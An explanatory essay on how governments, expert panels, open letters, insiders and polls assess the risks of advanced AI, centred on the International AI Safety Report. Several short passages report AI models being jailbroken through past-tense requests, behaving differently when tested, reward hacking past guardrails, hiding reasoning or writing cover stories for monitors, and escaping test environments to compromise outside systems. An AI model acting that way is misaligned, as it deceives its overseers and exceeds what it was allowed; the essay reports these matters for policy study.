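# How governments and treaty bodies assess the risks of advanced AI

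## What a structured risk assessment is and why governments want one for AI

A structured risk assessment is a documented, repeatable procedure for identifying possible harms, analysing their likelihood and severity, and judging whether they are acceptable. Governments and international organisations run such assessments for floods, epidemics, food shortages and nuclear safety. Since 2023 they have also been setting them up for advanced artificial intelligence, especially general-purpose AI. This term refers to models and systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do them.

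Much of the work on assessing AI risk goes back to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on what AI systems can do and what could go wrong. That request led to the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report for short). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second edition that the governments wanted it because institutions that understand a risk clearly can act in proportion to its severity and likelihood. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who led research for the UN's advisory body on AI, adds more practically in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that unless someone can compare risk levels from year to year, nobody will know whether AI policy is having the effect it should.

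### Hazard, risk, likelihood and severity

A hazard is anything that may cause harm. The *Hazard* entry in the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's terminology covers natural processes such as earthquakes, technological failures such as a burst dam, and human activities. Likelihood is the probability that a given harm occurs over some period, and severity is how bad it would be. Risk combines the two. A river that floods an empty valley every spring is a hazard with almost no risk, but the same flood would pose a large risk if there were a town in the valley. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

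Likelihood and severity can be combined in more than one way. The simplest is to multiply them. A flood with a one-in-ten chance each year and €10 million of damage then has an expected loss of €1 million a year, and so does a flood with a one-in-a-hundred chance and €100 million of damage. Only the second might bankrupt the town, which is why assessors often keep likelihood and severity separate instead of reporting only the product. Severity sometimes can't be expressed as a number at all. There is no agreed unit for the harm of a wrongful arrest, for example. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* examines this problem in the AI Act, where the definition of risk implies quantities but the risks in question include those to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement.

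### The steps, in the case of floods

*Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard (ISO 31000), sets out the usual sequence. An organisation fixes its scope and criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks, treats those that need it, and records, reports and reviews the results. Flood planning follows this sequence closely. The European Union's *Directive 2007/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as the Floods Directive, requires every member state to go through it for each of its river basins.

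An assessment's scope sets which events and harms it covers. The directive defines a flood as water temporarily covering land that is normally dry, and states may exclude floods from sewers. The harms covered are those to human health, the environment, cultural heritage and economic activity.

To identify the risks, the authorities start with existing maps of terrain and land use, records of past floods that did serious damage, and studies of how climate change may affect flooding. From these they pick out the areas where a significant risk exists or seems likely.

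The next step, analysis, is to draw two sets of maps for those areas. Hazard maps show where the water would go and how deep it would be in up to three scenarios: an extreme event, a flood with a likely return period of at least 100 years and, where appropriate, a frequent flood. Risk maps show the consequences in the same scenarios, including roughly how many inhabitants the flood would affect and which industrial plants might leak. A flood with a return period of 100 years has a one per cent chance of happening in any year, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent.

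Evaluation compares the results with criteria. The directive's only criterion is the word "significant", and its drafters left states to apply it, noting only that a flood in a thinly populated area might not qualify. States make this judgement before they draw the detailed maps, so they don't strictly follow the standard's order of steps. Other procedures have much firmer criteria. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the questionnaire that Canadian federal agencies must complete before automating a decision about people. It has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. Level I calls for basic documentation, while Level IV, which covers matters such as parole, calls for outside peer review and a human who can override the system.

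Finally, states publish the flood assessments and maps, send them to the European Commission, and review them every six years. When they update their plans, they must also explain any promised measures they did not carry out.

### Assessment and management

Mapping a flood is assessment, while deciding what to do about it is management, which the directive covers in its own chapter. Given the same map, one town may raise its dykes while another stops building on the floodplain and accepts that some cellars will flood. The European Union left member states to set their own objectives for managing floods because floods and the damage they cause differ from place to place.

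Writers define risk assessment differently. Irigoyen and colleagues include only identification and analysis, whereas the ISO standard adds evaluation. Bengio and colleagues use "risk management" for the whole cycle, including assessment. The difference matters because evaluation requires judgments that science alone cannot settle. A hydrologist can say that a flood has a one per cent chance each year, but whether that is tolerable depends on who bears the loss and what protection would cost, and somebody has to choose the threshold. For AI, the developer often chooses it, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

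This largely explains why most expert panels may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, so that governments with different values can work from the same findings. Fournier-Tombs wants the UN's AI panel to stay neutral on policy too, and points out that countries differ in how much AI they use and how much risk they will tolerate. Governments may agree on facts even when they would never agree on a rule. A panel that recommended rules would also give anyone who disliked those rules a reason to doubt its findings.

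This neutrality is limited, however, because someone still decides which harms to assess. The 2026 Safety Report concentrates on risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the 2025 edition addressed. One reason for the narrower scope was to complement the UN's work, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will see a different list of risks from one who reads the 2025 edition.

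### What makes a procedure repeatable

An informal warning, typically an open letter, is a public statement of danger that scientists, insiders or citizens make without a mandate or a fixed method. It differs from a structured assessment in every feature that makes a procedure repeatable.

| Feature | Structured assessment | Informal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Written down, so that another team could follow it | Whatever reasoning the signatories find convincing |
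| Responsibility | A named body answers for the result | Signatories speak for themselves and owe no follow-up |
| Evidence | On record, with sources and gaps | May include evidence, or may rest on reputation or inside knowledge |
| Schedule | Set dates | Whenever someone is alarmed enough |
| Comparison | Same questions each round, so that changes show | Two warnings seldom measure the same thing |

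A government that receives two open letters warning about AI three years apart cannot tell from them whether the danger has grown. Such warnings can still be right. An engineer inside a company may know of a danger months before any panel is due to report, and a fixed method can miss dangers its designers did not think to ask about.

Fournier-Tombs sorts the UN's existing risk assessments by who collects the data and who analyses them. For climate change, an international panel assesses the whole world. For famine, the UN assesses vulnerable countries one by one, and intervention can follow once food insecurity passes a set level. For epidemics and nuclear safety, states assess themselves and report back, which makes use of local knowledge but leads to uneven quality. In other fields, the UN only gathers data and leaves the analysis to national bodies. She expects the AI panel to begin with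 the global approach and add national ones later. Every change of scope, even a sensible one, makes some later results impossible to compare with earlier ones, and she warns that the early results must be measurable in a way that later ones can match.

### Why AI strains the ordinary methods

Canada's questionnaire works because each project has a stated purpose, a known source of data and an identifiable group of people whom it affects. A general-purpose model has no such fixed use. Hospitals, banks and schools may all build on the same one, and its developer cannot list in advance what people will try. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. They also describe a study in which models that developers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy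 theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The tuned models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

Flood planners can also use past floods to estimate how often floods occur. The record for AI is short and uneven. Evidence on some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, is now robust, but even for these, systematic data on frequency and severity remain scarce. Risks that depend on future capabilities have no past events from which to estimate a frequency, so assessors rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

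AI also changes too quickly for the six-year review cycle that suits a river, which stays roughly the same between reviews. According to the 2026 Safety Report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The report's evidence stops at December 2025, so that figure was a year old by the end of 2026.

The hardest problem may be that the companies under assessment hold the best evidence. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up in development and how the model did on internal tests. They disclose only part of this, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security. They also have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can use. A government can send its own surveyors to a river, but an outside team cannot rebuild a leading model to check the developer's account,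 because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when tested.

### The evidence dilemma

These difficulties leave governments in what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They can act early on limited evidence, or wait for firm evidence and risk acting too late. Some governments and other rule-makers, for example, acted early by tying safety requirements to the amount of computation used to train a model, a rough proxy for its capability. Developers then found ways to improve models by using more computation when the model is in use, so the requirements may now cover less than their designers intended. The risk of waiting, however, led several companies to add extra safeguards to models they released in 2025. Their tests had not proved the models dangerous but could not rule out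 that they would help novices develop biological weapons, and the companies judged that waiting for proof would be worse.

Some policies ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Incident reporting, disclosure rules and whistleblower protections help a government learn more about the risk while committing it to fairly little. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to take such measures. It is uncertain how useful they will be, and they do not help much against a harm that is severe the first time it happens.

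### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Decision makers can ignore even a sound assessment. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied why some scientific advice is used and the rest ignored, drawing on cases such as El Niño forecasting in southern Africa and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They concluded that advice works when its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate at once, and published this answer in a journal the next year as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Salient advice is relevant to a decision the audience faces and arrives in time to be used. Credible advice is scientifically adequate, with facts and causal explanations that hold up and sources that deserve trust. Legitimate advice comes from a fair process, and fairness depends partly on whose concerns the assessors took into account.

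An assessment needs a minimum of each quality, and plenty of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, fell short on salience. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored it because it addressed questions that did not interest them much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over credibility from the start, with peer review and strict vetting of participants, but it still ran into trouble when members from developing countries asked why so few of their scientists were taking part.

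Improving one quality can weaken another. Letting officials help choose the questions makes the answers more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Scientists can protect their credibility by excluding officials, though they may then answer questions that officials don't need answered. Wider participation makes the process fairer but can make it less focused. Cash and colleagues do not think the trade-off is always so stark. One remedy is to involve different groups at different stages, as the US National Assessment of Climate Change did when it had regional groups help set the agenda and then gave the analysis to experts.

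The theory's weak point is that it posits thresholds without specifying where they lie. If governments ignored an assessment, one can always conclude afterward that it fell below a threshold, so the claim is hard to refute. The theory is more useful as a list of ways an assessment can fail, and it identifies one problem for AI quite well. Assessors need the companies' information to say anything relevant about the newest models, but the more they depend on the companies for it, the less some readers will trust the result.

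Several bodies now do this work for AI. The Safety Report synthesises existing research in successive editions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), made up of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, is to assess risks, opportunities and impacts every year. Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test what particular models can do. In the European Union, a scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. The Council of Europe, which has its own AI treaty, offers HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

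## How scientists, insiders and the public raise the alarm

Most informal warnings about AI are open letters, and most of these letters start with a small nonprofit. Its staff write a short text, recruit well-known people to sign it, release it on a day when journalists are likely to notice, and invite more signatures. More recently, insiders at AI companies have begun to publish their own warnings, and pollsters regularly ask people how worried they are about AI.

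Four texts from 2023 to 2025 are the best known. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive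 tasks.

### How the lists fill up

The organisers have different rules for who can sign and how signatures are checked. The red lines call's organisers invite people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" and review each submission before publishing it. Anyone can sign the pause letter, but the Future of Life Institute publishes signatures only after an email check, filtering for spam and duplicates, and review by a vetting team. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes a simpler check, by email or personal contact. Such checks confirm that a real person signed, but not that the person knows anything about AI. They matter because a forged celebrity signature could embarrass everyone else on the list.

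Even the number of signatures can be hard to establish. The superintelligence statement had more than 15,000 on the day of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute, and soon passed 50,000. In July 2026 the statement's own website showed 71,390, while the institute's main site has listed 134,015. The two figures may differ partly because they were recorded at different times. The smaller one includes 5,000 signatures from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post sharing the text on its release day, plex (2025) suspected that Ekō checked signatures less strictly.

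An exact count would still be poor evidence of expert opinion, because a list of 300 names looks the same whether the organisers approached 400 people or 40,000. The list also leaves out people who think the danger is exaggerated.

Organisers also value a broad range of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, among those who signed the superintelligence statement with Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. Such a list shows politicians that the cause has support across party lines, but only a few of the signatories add to the evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous.

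Some signatories also work on structured assessments. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the red lines call. Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, also signed the red lines call. They argue for policy in these letters but not in the report. A sceptical reader may still wonder whether their views influenced their choice of evidence.

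### What the texts claim and demand

The table compares the four texts with a statement that employees of AI companies published in July 2026.

| Text | Addressed to | Demand | Time limit | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs, and governments if the labs do not act | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody in particular | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | None | Hundreds at launch |
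| Red lines call, September 2025 | Governments | Agree on international limits, with enforcement | Agreement by the end of 2026 | More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody in particular | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | 71,390 or 134,015, depending on the site |
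| Employee statement, July 2026 | The US government | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | None | 1,171 |

People are less likely to sign a statement the more it would require of them. The pause letter contains a footnoted argument and calls for audited safety protocols and new regulators as well as the pause. The extinction statement is 22 words long and requires nothing of anyone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, which they could do without changing their companies' plans.

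The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute also want their short statements to create "common knowledge", which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet while she thinks she is alone. Once she sees hundreds of colleagues on a public list, speaking up is less risky for her.

None of the texts gives a probability, which is defensible for the extinction statement. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of eight million lives, so the claim that the risk deserves priority holds for almost any probability a signatory might have in mind. But the difference between 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent matters a great deal to a minister choosing between, for example, a reporting rule and a ban.

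The public calls also leave key terms open. The pause letter called on developers to show that their systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", which puts the burden of proof on them but does not explain what would count as proof. The superintelligence statement would lift its ban after "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in", but does not say who would judge either. The red lines organisers give examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and banning systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. They endorse none of these and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. A government can therefore support the call while rejecting every example, which makes support easier to get but less informative.

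### After the launch

Open letters have no set follow-up procedure. No leading lab announced the pause that the 2023 signatories wanted, and the signatories had not stated in the letter what they would do in that case.

The red lines organisers did more to follow up. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent signatories at the launch, which the organisers timed for the opening of the General Assembly. By their own account, they then held six workshops in five countries within six months and spoke with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently each time, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harm to children. But the organisers convened the workshops and had their own list of examples, so this agreement is weaker evidence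 than agreement among unconnected groups would be. They had asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but their account of the first months mentions only meetings and supportive politicians, with no draft.

In September 2026 more than 100 experts called for independent oversight of the leading AI companies, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*. The next month, after AI models had escaped from test environments and compromised outside systems, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed another letter. The signatories wanted an international body to set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026).

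Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, replied to that letter that the AI Act was already sufficient. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign it and argued that the incidents came from engineering failures, not from an existential risk. Readers cannot settle this dispute by reputation, because all three men won the same prize. Neither the signatories of such letters nor their critics have to weigh the competing explanations. An expert panel would at least have to write down both, compare them with the incident records and state how confident it was in each.

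### Warnings from inside the companies

Insiders see models that outsiders cannot test, so their warnings may contain information that a public letter lacks. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

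The signatories argue that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say society may need to buy time, but competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. They therefore want the US government to support an international effort to develop one.

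The statement asks for the means to slow AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to use them. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported it as a demand for the slowdown itself. Some signatories did want that, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who commented that survival requires coordinating to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement might help to establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Since people with either view could sign, a government can't tell from the statement how many of the 1,171 signatories would slow down today.

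How much common knowledge helps depends on what the companies want. If each would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, learning that the others feel the same could be enough. But if each would prefer to race ahead while the others slowed, a list of signatures won't stop them, and somebody has to verify and enforce an agreement. The employees' request for technical and governance tools makes most sense in the second situation.

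*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Models learn by trial and error to earn rewards, and the more capable ones have become better at cheating for a higher score, even if that means bypassing safety guardrails. Some of the most advanced models have also hidden their reasoning or written a cover story for the humans who monitor it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

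OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company denied the concern in its reply. Anonymity protects people who could lose their jobs, but it also makes the account hard to weigh. Readers can't tell whether "many employees" means fifty or five hundred, and they have no test results to examine.

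Company leaders have raised the alarm under their own names. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei complained that some of the least sensible voices had dominated discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer.

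On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined five elements for legislation: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are large. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which suggests that one company's restraint does little by itself.

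Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own proposal that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

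OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing limits on AI models on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better predictor scores lower. A week later, on 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The two companies' leaders thus agree that limits may be necessary but not on how to tell when a model has reached one.

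These authors know more about the newest models than almost anyone else, and they also stand to gain or lose a great deal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic was leading the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that slow everyone might suit a company that is ahead. But some of Amodei's proposals would burden Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause.

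Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points but criticises him from the other direction. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will lead competitors to adopt the same standard. Mowshowitz thinks that standard is badly inadequate and that Anthropic, by competing to build superintelligence, draws other companies into the race. Both critics have reason to want evidence that does not depend on a chief executive's word. Embedded evaluators with employee-level access could supply some of it, if they are free to publish what they find.

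### What polls measure

Pollsters avoid one weakness of open letters by choosing whom to ask. The polling centre AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. The surveys' questions were worded differently, so the result probably does not depend on one pollster's wording.

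Wording changes the size of a poll result. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent combines people who are very concerned with those who are only somewhat concerned. A comment under plex's post quotes a finding that only 5 per cent of people support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". Few people would be likely to pick that option if pollsters described it in those words.

People's level of concern also doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent may be very concerned, because 1 per cent is a lot when everyone could die, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent may feel resigned. With a random sample of 1,000 adults, AP-NORC's 64 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that margin describes uncertainty about what adults think. Most respondents have never tested a frontier model, and polling ten times as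 many of them would not measure the danger any better.

Polls are good evidence about consent. A government can use them to learn whether voters would tolerate slower progress in return for more safety, and they bear directly on the "strong public buy-in" that the superintelligence statement requires. Pollsters can also repeat the same question every year to see whether the share of people worried about survival is rising, although a rise would not show whether the danger has grown too.

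### Fast, broad and hard to check

An informal warning can appear within days. Employees published their statement in the same month that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the 400 scientists followed about three months later. The 2026 Safety Report came too early to cover the break-in. Chemists likewise warned of damage to the ozone layer long before any treaty body existed to assess it.

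Signatories can also raise matters that no panel has a mandate to judge. The concerns behind the superintelligence statement include the loss of dignity and civil liberties. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*, a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Some of these groups object to what AI may do to work and community even if every system functions safely. They can call an outcome wrong, which a panel that must stay neutral on policy usually cannot do.

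Legislators use such warnings. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak up before Congress regulated the industry. Her question implies that the number of people warning is a measure of the danger, but that number also rises when organisers get better at collecting signatures.

The larger weakness is that nobody has to go back and check a warning. The pause letter is still online with its threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4", which leading models passed long ago. Its organisers published a new text in 2025. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that it called for a ban instead of a temporary pause, but the text gives no reason for the change.

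Most sentences in the open letters are compatible with any outcome. The red lines organisers come closer to making a claim that events could refute. In their answers to common questions, they cite a forecast that AI will become capable of replicating itself autonomously on the internet, with 2027 as the median date. That forecast could turn out to be wrong, which would give people some evidence of how reliable the forecasters are.

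### The distraction objection

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models. Within days of the letter's release, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, published a reply. They argued that the letter drew attention to hypothetical future systems and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. The argument is that public attention is limited, so headlines about extinction displace headlines about biased hiring systems. A company may also benefit if regulators focus on possible future systems instead of the products it already sells.

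One objection to warnings about extinction is that people who hear them will care less about present harms. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered in its press release for the extinction statement that governments should address the risk of extinction while they deal with immediate problems such as malicious use and misinformation. Whether governments can do both is partly an empirical question.

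In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested that prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about different harms. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Participants remained much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

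The result is strong evidence against the idea that fear of one danger crowds out fear of another in people's minds, but weaker evidence against the same objection applied to institutions. Parliaments, regulators and newspapers have limited time and staff, so any of them could neglect biased hiring systems while the public still worried about both dangers. Testing that would mean comparing how legislators, regulators and editors spent their time before and after a prominent warning.

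## How the International AI Safety Report gathers and weighs evidence

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support a review of what scientists knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's short statement *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work and promised him a secretariat. The writers were to summarise the best existing research and identify where more was needed, without producing new material or recommending policy.

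The report also had to come out before the next summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for India's summit later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This timing means ministers have the findings when they meet, which helps with what Cash and colleagues call salience.

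### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the work. The UK government said it took inspiration from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under these rules, the chair makes the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, down to the wording.

Bengio led a writing team of more than 30 people for the 2026 edition. Including advisers, over 100 experts contributed, and their views differ. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for doubting forecasts of extinction.

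Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated representatives. Canada's nominee on the July 2025 list was its chief science adviser, and Brazil's was a professor of mathematics and computing. According to the UK government's membership page for the *International AI Safety Report*, members also promote the findings in their own countries.

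The report goes through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first read early drafts of the chapters. The writers then combine the chapters and send them to the Panel, the senior advisers, about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies can catch errors that no outsider would notice, but they have reason to want gentler wording about their own products. The writers decide which comments to accept. The published edition names the reviewing organisations but does not include their comments, so readers can't tell what any company asked for.

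Under the 2024 rules, the chair and the secretariat must seek consensus if Panel members disagree. If that fails, the chair decides. Members then see a nearly final version, and anyone who still objects can have their objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules formally covered only the first report, but the chair had ultimate responsibility for the second edition too.

The Panel can give only technical feedback and can't veto a sentence or endorse a policy. By contrast, governments must approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers. In 2026, the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final text, and the edition came out anyway. If the text had needed every government's approval, American officials could have held it up or bargained over its wording. The drawback is that governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved.

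The arrangement also relies heavily on one person's judgement. Because Bengio has signed public warnings about AI, the report's balance depends largely on whether the advisers and reviewers would catch a slant.

### Choosing the risks and the studies

Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change, what emerging risks it poses, and how well the available ways of managing those risks work. They cover eight emerging risks, meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities:

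- AI-generated content and crime
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on jobs
- effects on human autonomy

The International AI Safety Report classes the last two risks as systemic because they result from widespread use of AI across society. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

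The narrower scope is open to criticism because the International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy but kept effects on jobs and autonomy, which are just as much social questions. Its defence is that the narrower scope leaves room for the UN Panel, and that a synthesis helps most where the science is thinnest, because the evidence dilemma is worst there. This division of labour makes sense for governments that read both bodies' work, but it leaves nobody responsible for comparing the risks on the two lists. A minister deciding whether to spend money on biosecurity or on auditing hiring systems would have to make that comparison alone.

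The writers have wide discretion over which studies to cite. The 2024 rules require them to use high-quality sources and state the sources' limitations where relevant, but do not define "high-quality" or specify how to search for studies. A systematic review in medicine usually lists its search terms and inclusion criteria so that another team can find the same papers. A second team following the Safety Report's rules could repeat the drafting and review but might well cite different studies. The 2026 edition has 1,451 references in 220 pages, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Readers can check these references, but they cannot tell which studies the writers left out.

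The rules also allow sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves so fast. Journal review can take a year, and the December 2025 cut-off for evidence fell only about two months before the edition came out. Requiring peer review would have excluded much of the research on that year's models. Expert reviewers of the draft can make up for some of the missing peer review, but they read a summary of hundreds of studies and can't examine each one as closely as a journal's referees would.

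### Biological weapons, a year later

Each risk chapter summarises the evidence, notes what has changed since January 2025, lists gaps in the evidence and discusses the choices facing policymakers. The chapter on biological and chemical weapons shows how the report updates a judgement.

The main question is how much more a person could do towards making a weapon with AI than without it, a difference researchers call uplift. In a typical uplift study, researchers give some participants an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well each group does. Asking people to make a real pathogen could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often set harmless tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

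Earlier uplift studies found no effect, or small effects that were mostly not statistically significant. In a newer study, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks chosen to resemble acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues also cite a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts. The practical knowledge tested usually comes only from working in a laboratory.

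The International AI Safety Report's note on changes since January 2025 says that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. Earlier evidence showed effects that might be nothing, and the effects now look substantial, but the report still uses the cautious word "suggest". This caution is justified because the earlier studies were small, their participants may not have resembled real attackers, and the models they tested soon became outdated. A negative result from an old model is weak evidence about a new one, and a single positive result could also be wrong.

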